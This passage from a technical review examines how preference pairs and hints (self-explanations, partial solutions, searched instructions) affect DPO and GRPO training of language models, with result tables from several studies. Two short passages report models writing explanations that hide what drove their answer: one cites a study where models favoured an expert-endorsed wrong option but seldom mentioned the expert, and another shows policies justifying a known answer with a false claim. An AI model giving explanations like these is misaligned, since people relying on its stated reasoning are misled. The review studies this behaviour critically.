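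Zhou and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained Llama 3.2 3B on expert solutions to MATH problems. The loss quickly fell to a low value, but accuracy hardly improved. Wang, Chen and colleagues saw a similar collapse in the loss when GPT-4o wrote every chosen response, so the policy may also have learned to recognize the author. The author would have been easy to recognize in some of the MATH solutions. For example, the expert computes 9!/8! by canceling terms in one line, while the policy's self-explanation defines a factorial, shows that 9! = 9 × 8!, and then divides.

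Zhou and colleagues compared the two kinds of chosen response directly, with the policy's own unaided attempt as the rejected one. They did this offline and also online, with fresh samples from the updated policy. These are the percentages of test problems solved at least once in four tries:

| Policy and test | Offline, self-explanations | Offline, expert solutions | Online, self-explanations | Online, expert solutions |
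|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | 45.7 | 38.7 | 50.2 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 71.2 | 63.7 | 81.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MATH | 54.3 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K | 80.1 | 69.6 | 85.4 | 76.3 |

Self-explanations did better than expert solutions in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by 7 to 11 points. Expert solutions did better by 3.4 points for Llama on MATH in the online version, although Zhou and colleagues describe their method as consistently better. Training on expert solutions gave better results online than offline in every row. The expert solutions stay the same throughout training, so that gain presumably came from fresh rejected responses. The table has no row for ordinary DPO on the policy's own right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether self-explanations are better than more sampling.

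### The hardest MATH problems

The more striking results come from reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues added a small fine-tuning term to GRPO that rewards the policy for reproducing a self-explanation, so that a group of answers that are all wrong still gives it something to learn from. They compared this with plain GRPO and with a version whose extra term used expert solutions. MATH grades its problems from level 1 to level 5, and these are the results for Qwen2.5 3B on the two hardest levels of the test set:

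| Policy | Tries per problem | Level 4 solved | Level 5 solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with self-explanations | 4 | 76% | 23% |
| GRPO with expert solutions | 4 | 65% | 12% |
| Plain GRPO | 4 | 39% | 2% |
| Untrained | 128 | 42% | 9% |

On level 1, all four scored between 91% and 97%. After training with self-explanations, the policy solved more than twice as many level 5 problems in 4 tries as it had in 128 tries before training, so the training seems to have done more than make the policy consistent.

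The 9% is suspiciously low, though. The older Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 98% of Iyengar's sample of MATH problems given many attempts. If some of the untrained model's failures came from formatting or cut-off answers, part of the gain may not be new mathematical ability. Over the whole test set, the advantage over plain GRPO also shrank from 18 points for Qwen2.5 3B to 5 points for the 7-billion-parameter version, which was trained with a method that updates far fewer parameters.

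### Justifying an answer known in advance

A policy that is shown the answer can write working that only appears to lead to it. One of the self-explanations that Zhou and colleagues print does this in part. A box holds three cards that are black on both sides, two that are red on both sides, and one with a side of each colour. The problem asks how likely it is that a drawn card showing a red side is also red on the other side. Without the answer, the policy assigned all five red sides to the two all-red cards and answered 1. With the answer, it correctly found that four of the five red sides belong to those cards, which gives 4/5. But it also stated that the box has 6 sides, when six cards have 12. The false count doesn't affect the result, and Zhou and colleagues mark every step as correct in their annotated summary. Training on this response would reinforce the false count along with the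 correct reasoning.

Models will also defend wrong answers. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions with a statement that an expert had favoured a particular wrong option. As a result, the models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When they explained their answers, three mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases and the fourth in 6.4%. So a fluent explanation that ends in the given answer is poor evidence that the reasoning supports that answer. The danger is greatest when the answer is easy to guess. Zelikman and colleagues warn that yes-or-no questions yield many poor explanations, and leave open how to filter them out.

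One response is to compare several explanations. *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (2025) collects some written with guidance and some without, finds the steps that most of them share, and has the model write a short version with only those steps. DPO then trains the model to prefer this version to the other explanations. This should remove a stray claim like the six sides, but not a mistake that most of the explanations make.

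Another way to help the policy is to reveal the start of a solution instead of its end. The policy must then work out the answer, and a verifier can check it.

### Starting from part of a solution

When a policy gets each of five steps right 40% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success only 8% of the time. If the prompt already supplies the first three steps, the policy succeeds in 0.4² = 16% of attempts, and 75% of groups contain at least one success.

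Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, used human-written solutions in this way. They selected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they gave the model solution openings of different lengths and kept the shortest from which it succeeded at least once. If none worked, they used an opening of random length, less than a quarter of the solution. They then ran GRPO on equal numbers of problems with and without this help. The model trained only on what it wrote after the human text.

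Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, needed no human solutions. Their method, PrefixRL, samples from the starting model until it has one correct solution to each problem. It cuts that solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, which gives three assisted versions of the problem to train on alongside the original. Their main model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had first taught to reason at length, and for it they chose 1,000 problems with no success in 512 attempts. Finding a solution to each problem takes a lot of compute, but the developer has to do it only once and can reuse solutions from earlier training runs.

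Qu and colleagues suggest that practice at finishing solutions helps a policy start them because, once it can finish from some intermediate point, an unaided attempt only has to reach a similar point. Models that reason at length often go back over earlier steps, so even an assisted attempt gives them practice near the beginning. To test this, Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the partial solution. It then did better with help and worse without it.

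Setlur and colleagues found that the skill carried over even when they trained only on assisted problems. Accuracy rose first for beginnings of about the trained length, then for shorter ones, and finally for problems with no help. This took much longer when they trained with only very long beginnings. The policy also learned to do more than copy the beginnings. On one problem, more than half of the beginnings referred to the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first about 90% of the assisted responses did too. During training, the policy shifted away from that theorem toward another that had appeared in under 2% of its responses. It made the same change when it worked unaided.

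With equal compute, including the compute used to find the solutions, PrefixRL was more accurate on the original training problems than the best alternative, which fine-tuned on the same solutions before reinforcement learning. The gap was 45 percentage points for Llama and 30 for Qwen3-4B. Llama's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. Solutions from Qwen worked about as well for Llama as its own.

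### Easy problems can hold back hard ones

*POPE*'s gains were smaller when the training set contained only hard problems, but its experiments also show what happens when a developer mixes in easy ones. Qu and colleagues used 256 hard problems throughout. The last column shows accuracy on HMMT 2025, a student competition usually considered harder than AIME:

| Training | Hard problems, one try | Hard problems, 16 tries | HMMT, one try |
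|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Hard only | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Hard, with and without help | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 37.2% |
| Hard, with and without help, and 256 easy | 14.3% | 38.9% | 38.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| Hard, with and without help, and 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

Without help, adding easy problems cut accuracy on the hard ones from 13.6% to 8.2% and then to 2.2%. All three figures are above the starting 0.6%, so the policy still improved, but by much less. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which training keeps improving what already earns a reward and neglects or damages the rest.

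An experiment with just two problems suggests that the simpler explanation, that the hard problems made up a smaller share of the training, is incomplete. An easy problem closely related to the hard one slightly sped up learning on the hard one, while an equally easy but unrelated problem slowed it down a great deal. This counts against dropping hard prompts in the hope that training on easier ones will enable the model to handle them.

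The second row also shows that the policy learned to solve some of the hard problems without help. Failing 128 times in a row is compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%. Qu and colleagues expect that the beginning of a solution may not be enough for still harder problems, where the model lacks the necessary knowledge.

### Searching for a helpful prompt

*P2O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy better instructions instead of any part of a solution. A problem counts as hard if at most one of six attempts succeeds. After each pass through the training data, a language model reads the policy's failed attempts and proposes new instructions, and a search procedure keeps those that let the policy solve more of the hard problems. The policy then answers these problems with the instructions in its prompt, but the update treats each response as an answer to the original prompt.

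With Qwen3-4B and 5,000 training problems, this raised the average over six maths benchmarks to 63.0%, compared with 54.9% for GRPO with the same amount of sampling. With a second training set, the method reached 64.7%, and the best GRPO run 60.5%. In all six main comparisons, a copy of the policy from before training wrote better instructions for this purpose than Kimi-K2, a much stronger model. Lu and colleagues suggest that the policy can learn more easily from instructions close to its own way of reasoning.

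Removing the instructions before the update was essential. When Lu and colleagues left them in, the average for one version of the method fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, below plain GRPO, because the policy had come to depend on them. *POPE* and PrefixRL keep the help in the prompt and still improve unaided performance, possibly because they also train on the unaided problems. But PrefixRL worked even without those problems, so the kind of help may also matter.

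*POPE*, PrefixRL and *P2O* all use reinforcement learning with a verifier, so their results are only indirect evidence about preference pairs. A developer could pair a successful assisted solution, as the chosen response, with an unaided failure, but this turns the assisted solution into a fixed training target. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned on human beginnings followed by the model's own successful endings, accuracy on the hard problems was 5.1%, against 13.6% for reinforcement learning with no help. DPO would add a rejected response, which might improve on this, but it would also let the policy learn to tell assisted solutions from unaided ones. For example, self-explanations tend to be more detailed, and DPO could reward the detail instead of the reasoning.

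### Requests with no answer to reveal

A request for a cover letter or travel advice has no single correct answer to put in the prompt, but a hint can take other forms. In *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)*, Zhao and Li (2025) use outside models to identify fabricated details in a response and write a short hint about them. The policy answers again with the hint, and DPO trains it to prefer the new response to the old one. They argue that two ordinary samples from one policy often share the same errors, which makes the contrast between them weak. The hint strengthens the contrast, and the policy still writes both responses. The critic must be able to spot the error but doesn't need to be able to write a better response.

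Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, do without an outside model. One model invents requests together with hints, and the policy answers each request twice, with and without the hint. DPO always takes the hinted response as chosen. To measure the effect of a hint $h$ on the unaided response $y$, which has $T$ tokens, they use

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, h, y_{<t})\big].$$

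A large $\delta$ means that the hint makes the policy much less likely to write what it wrote before. The model that invents the requests learns to make $\delta$ large, but training uses only the half of the pairs with the lowest $\delta$, partly because a very large shift may mean that the hint revealed the answer. Training also excludes pairs in which the hinted response is more than 2.5 times as long as the other.

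After two rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 24.1% to 27.9%. Qwen3-8B-Base's fell from 8.9% to 8.5%, although its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 7.2% to 12.4%. The gains are modest, and the filter seems to have contributed little to them, since keeping every pair gave Qwen almost the same average over all benchmarks after one round (34.7% against 35.0%).

The weak point is that nothing checks whether the hinted response is better. Huang, Liu and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best possible policy only if wrong labels are rare. If the policy handles a request badly even with the hint, both responses in the pair are bad again, and no one has judged which response is less bad. A judge could discard hinted responses that fall below a fixed standard, as the annotators of HelpSteer3-Preference did, but *G-Zero* was designed to avoid relying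 on a judge.

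## Whether the preferred response must be good or only better

Extra sampling, stronger models and hints are all ways to get a good chosen response for the pair. They are worth the effort only if the policy learns much more from a good response than from a bad one paired with something worse. Two groups of researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model and reached nearly opposite conclusions about this. Geng and colleagues concluded that the gap in quality between the two responses matters most, provided the chosen one is not much worse than what the policy already writes. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, concluded that the quality of the chosen response matters most and that the gap matters little.

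### Why the chosen response might set the limit

Pan and colleagues work out which policy DPO would reach if training drove the loss to its minimum. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of the chosen responses and $\pi_l$ that of the rejected ones. If the two are drawn independently, the result is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

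With $\beta = 1$ and rejected responses sampled from the reference model, the distribution of rejected responses, $\pi_l$, cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the trained policy is $\pi_w$, the distribution of chosen responses. Pan and colleagues take this to suggest that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve, and they think it unreasonable to expect a policy to write much better ones.

But they trained with $\beta = 0.1$, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. Suppose the policy is right in 1% of its attempts, the rejected responses are random samples from it, and 2% of the chosen responses are right. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy would be right 2% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio of 2 becomes 1,024, and the policy would be right 92% of the time, although 98% of the chosen responses were wrong. Real training stops well before the loss reaches its minimum, but the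 formula doesn't limit the improvement. The data must include some right answers, though, because if neither the chosen nor the rejected responses contain any, the ratio for a right answer is 0/0 and the formula doesn't determine its probability.

Pan and colleagues also prove that a gradient step leaves a response's probability unchanged if the response never appears in the data. This can't be quite right, because training the three-answer policy to prefer 62 over 144 lowered the probability of 72 from 1% to 0.65% in case A. The proof lets each response's probability move independently, although the probabilities must add up to one. If a policy has a separate logit for each answer, the step instead preserves the odds between any two absent answers, so a pair of failures can't favour the correct answer over other absent ones. In a real model it can, because the responses share parameters.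 Geng and colleagues' policy, for example, learned to write 81 headings from pairs that contained only two or three.

Their last theoretical result concerns pairs with fixed chosen responses and rejected ones sampled afresh from the current policy. For any policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0,$$

so pushing down random samples from the policy has no effect on average. When $\beta$ is small, what remains is roughly fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a pull towards the reference model. The experiment agrees. On UltraFeedback, this kind of DPO reached an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 37.6%, and plain fine-tuning on the same chosen responses reached 35.8%. If the chosen responses were bad, the policy would learn to imitate bad responses. Ordinary on-policy pairs are different, because a judge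 picks which of the two samples to reject, so the rejected ones are not random.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) emphasises the rejected response instead. A logarithm has no lower bound, so DPO can keep reducing the loss by making the rejected response less likely, whatever happens to the chosen one. Cutting the rejected response's probability from 1% to 0.01% reduces the loss as much as raising the chosen one's from 1% to 100%. This is compatible with Pan and colleagues' formula, which describes where training would end, not how training gets there.

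### Changing one response at a time

Pan and colleagues' experiments are more convincing than their theory. They started from the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 and used 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, another chat dataset. A reward model sorted five responses to each prompt from best to worst. The researchers then kept one side of the pair fixed and varied the other, averaging three runs each time:

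| Chosen | Rejected | UltraFeedback: AlpacaEval 2 | UltraFeedback: GSM8K | Open Assistant 2: AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.7% | 76.8% | 12.7% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 80.4% | 20.9% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 80.8% | 19.2% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 80.2% | 19.3% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 79.0% | 19.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 79.5% | 17.4% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 78.6% | 17.0% |
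| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 79.3% | 15.2% |

On UltraFeedback, the best and worst responses differed by 7.6 points on the reward model's scale. Replacing the worst rejected responses with high-ranked ones narrowed the gap to 2.3 points but lowered the win rate by only 2.9 percentage points. Replacing the best chosen responses with low-ranked ones left a wider gap of 3.6 points but lowered the win rate by 10.7 percentage points, so the size of the gap can't explain the larger fall.

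A second experiment controlled the chosen responses' average score and the gap separately:

| Average score of chosen | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% | 64.9% | 81.2% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% | 64.7% | 81.3% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% | 64.2% | 80.5% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% | 64.0% | 80.8% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% | 61.9% | 80.5% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% | 62.6% | 78.0% |

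When two datasets shared the same chosen responses, a wider gap between chosen and rejected responses added 1.4 points to the win rate in one case and 0.8 in the other. At similar gaps, raising the chosen score from −5.15 to −2.98 added 8.7 points, and raising it from −6.59 to −3.56 added 7.1. Pan and colleagues also report gains of 3.0 and 4.6 points from a wider gap, but the chosen responses in those comparisons also differed in quality, so the gap explains only part of those gains.

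This is good evidence that improving the chosen responses raises chat win rates. On GSM8K, the same two improvements added only 0.7 and 2.8 points. Even the least promising dataset, with poor chosen responses and a small gap between chosen and rejected, raised the win rate from 12.7% to 21.3%, though accuracy on a test of following instructions fell from 74.3% to 72.3%. Responses are ranked only against others to the same prompt, so the best of five responses to a hard prompt may be a failure, and a low-ranked response to an easy prompt may be acceptable. The experiments average over easy and hard prompts, so they don't isolate pairs in which both responses are bad.

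Pan and colleagues also put the policy's own responses into 10% of the pairs. This added 4.9 points when the other chosen responses were good and 1.9 when they were poor. The second gain is probably overstated, because its baseline matches the run with low-ranked chosen responses, while the stated quality of the chosen responses matches the medium-ranked ones. Against the medium-ranked baseline, the gain is 1.0.

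### The gap between models and the gap within a pair

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of gap. The generator-level gap is the difference in ability between the model that writes the chosen responses and the one that writes the rejected ones. The sample-level gap is the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair. They measured the sample-level gap by having an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, score each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as whether it uses the facts of the problem and whether each step follows from the last.

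Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, was trained on maths problems with two kinds of preference pairs. One kind preferred s1-7B's solutions to s1-3B's, with nobody checking the answers. The other preferred correct solutions to incorrect ones, both from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. The two kinds helped about equally. Fine-tuning on the s1-7B solutions alone made the model worse. These results support Geng and colleagues' finding and extend it to long reasoning.

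Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected responses and took the chosen responses from stronger models, up to Nemotron-49B. Maths scores hardly changed, but scores on science and coding, which were not in the training data, rose steadily. The average gap between chosen and rejected responses in how well each step followed from the last grew from 0.96 to 2.08. Lee and colleagues credit the wider gap for the improvement. But the gap widened only because the chosen responses got better, since the rejected model stayed the same, so Pan and colleagues' explanation fits these results just as well.

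Their next experiment included pairs of wrong answers. Nemotron-4B, which is about as good at maths as the policy, wrote both responses:

| Chosen | Rejected | Science and technical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 57.26% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 57.09% |
| Right | Right | 56.72% |
| Wrong | Right | 56.63% |

On maths, training on any of the four kinds of pair raised the score above the untrained policy's 71.1%. Right-over-wrong pairs gave the highest score, 73.0%, and wrong-over-wrong pairs gave the lowest, 71.9%. Lee and colleagues infer that the policy learns mostly from the quality of the reasoning rather than from whether the answer is right.

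There are reasons to doubt that. Apparently nothing ranked the two wrong solutions, so on average the preferred one was no better than the rejected one, and a quality gap can't explain the gain. Preferring wrong answers to right ones also helped. Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, which could account for some of a gain of about one point. The problems were also not very hard for Nemotron-4B. All four kinds of pair came from the same 3,500 problems, so the model must have solved each one at least twice and failed at least twice in eight attempts.

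The sample-level gap was useful for choosing data. Lee and colleagues took 16,500 pairs from s1-32B and s1-3B and trained on the 5,000 with the largest gaps. On hard maths, the results were within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with the full set. Selecting pairs by how well the steps followed from one another worked most consistently. However, they did not compare these results with training on 5,000 random pairs, which might have done as well.

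### Three results that don't fit together

Pan and colleagues' conclusion is hard to reconcile with three other results. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu 3 on pairs of responses from two small Qwen models, and it improved as much as it did with data whose chosen responses were much better. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that taking the chosen responses from a 70-billion-parameter model did not help on difficult chat prompts. Zhou and colleagues made large gains on the hardest maths problems with the policy's own explanations of the answer, and smaller gains with expert solutions.

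A good chosen response therefore seems unnecessary in the first case and insufficient in the second. In the third, the policy's own version works better as the chosen response than a higher-quality one. The choice of policy can't explain all of this, because Pan et al., Geng et al. and Xiao et al. all trained the same version of Tülu 3.

Part of the disagreement with Geng and colleagues disappears when their benchmarks are taken one at a time. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote their chosen responses was about as good as the policy on average, but it scored 63.1% on MATH, where the policy scored 31.2%, and 17.8% on AlpacaEval 2, where the policy scored 12.2%. Sorting the benchmarks by whether the model behind the chosen responses beat the untrained policy gives these average gains in points:

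| Chosen over rejected | Benchmarks where the chosen model beat the policy | Benchmarks where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | +8.1 (7 benchmarks) | +2.6 (4) |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | +8.4 (4) | +1.3 (7) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | +8.7 (1) | +1.4 (10) |

The policy improved far more on tasks where the chosen responses came from a model that was better than it, but it still improved a little, on average, where they came from a worse one. Both groups are therefore partly right. A gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses is enough for a small gain, and the gain is much larger when the chosen response is good. The effect of the chosen responses is probably smaller than it appears in the table, though, because the policy started with low scores on MATH and AlpacaEval 2 and may have had more room to improve there.

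### Who wrote each side

Pan and colleagues' five responses came from a mixture of models, so the source of a response predicted its label less reliably than in Xiao and colleagues' failed attempt. This difference probably explains much of the conflict between the two results, since He and colleagues' policy did badly when the chosen response always came from an outside source.

Length is only part of the problem. In Curci and colleagues' pairs from two sizes of OLMo 2, the chosen response was longer less than half the time, but training on the pairs still gave poor results.

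Yet authorship also predicted the label perfectly in Pan and colleagues' online experiment, where the policy wrote every rejected response, and that run had the highest win rate of any run whose chosen responses included none of the policy's own. The difference may be that the policy kept generating new rejected responses during training. If the rejected responses are fixed, the policy can lower the loss just by making those particular texts unlikely, but if they are regenerated, authorship keeps predicting the label until the policy writes like the chosen author. This also fits Zhou and colleagues' results, in which expert solutions worked better online than offline in all four comparisons. Nobody has reported repeating Xiao and colleagues' experiment with newly generated rejected responses, which would test the idea directly.

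### Small gaps and unreliable labels

Geng and colleagues found that widening the quality gap between the preferred and rejected responses stopped helping beyond a certain point, and Pan and colleagues found that widening an already clear gap helped only a little. The two groups measured quality on different scales, but both results suggest that the gap has to be large enough to learn from and that widening it further helps little.

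The labels don't have to be very accurate either. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their pairs, it disagreed with about a fifth of the original labels, but the trained policy's average fell only from 63.4 to 62.9. This is encouraging for pairs from two models. But Yao and colleagues' judges did little better than chance at ranking two wrong answers, and Geng and colleagues don't show that their method works with labels that poor.

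### How likely the policy is to write the chosen response

Zhou and colleagues argue that expert solutions are too unlikely under the policy to teach it much. Their measurements support this, since the policy assigned its own explanations a much higher probability than the expert solutions.

However, an unlikely chosen response is not always a problem. Tülu 3 learned well from the Qwen pairs, although it had written neither the chosen nor the rejected responses. It may therefore matter more that the two responses in a pair are similarly likely under the policy, so that likelihood doesn't indicate which model wrote a response.

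These experiments can't separate the two explanations, because the unlikely responses also came from a different author. A developer could separate them by sampling many correct solutions from the policy itself, then training one copy of the policy on the most likely solutions and another on the least likely. If likelihood matters independently of authorship, the first copy should do better.

### Prompts with a success rate near zero

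The studies also measure success differently. Pan and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues rely mostly on chat win rates, which can rise because a policy writes better answers to requests it could already handle. Lee and colleagues measure reasoning, but their wrong answers came from problems that a similar model could often solve. Only Zhou and colleagues report separate results for problems where the policy almost always failed, but their chosen responses were meant to be correct.

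The comparison that would settle the matter is therefore missing. An experiment could take prompts on which the policy fails in all of, say, 128 attempts, then train one copy to prefer a good response over a failure and another to prefer a mild failure over a severe one. Both sets of responses would need to come from the same author and have the same gap in quality within each pair. The experiment would then measure how often each copy solves such prompts unaided. Yao and colleagues' shortest-path experiment comes closest, but the policy could already solve some of those problems.

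### Older and smaller models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. Zhou and colleagues' main results, from July 2025, use models with 3 billion parameters. In August 2025, Pan and colleagues published results for a policy built on a 2024 base model. Lee and colleagues published in April 2026 but still trained a model with 8 billion parameters. Most of the models Curci and colleagues trained for their October 2026 paper were already two or three years old.

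The conclusions that depend only on the DPO loss hold for a model of any size. A pair still gives only the difference between two responses, and the effects of random samples from the policy still cancel out on average. The measured quantities, such as the point at which a wider gap stops helping, depend on the policy and the judge, so they should not be carried over to other setups.

Xiao and colleagues found almost no difference between hard and easy prompts for the strongest of their three policies. Lee and colleagues suggest that their maths scores levelled off because the policy was already good at maths. In both cases, a stronger policy may find the same prompts easier. If so, the problem would return with harder prompts.

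In *Research in the Wild*, a set of slides about building Olmo 3, Geng and Lambert (2026) describe practical complications with larger models. Some models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. They also found that a fine-tuned model that scored lower than another before DPO could score much higher after it. A developer who compares preference datasets on one starting model may therefore have to repeat the comparison on the next.

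For the strongest current models, the hardest prompts are often ones that no other model can solve and whose responses are difficult for judges to assess. A developer can still use a verifier for some of these prompts. For the rest, the only available pairs may consist of two failed responses with an unreliable preference label, and none of these experiments tested that case on a model of comparable strength.
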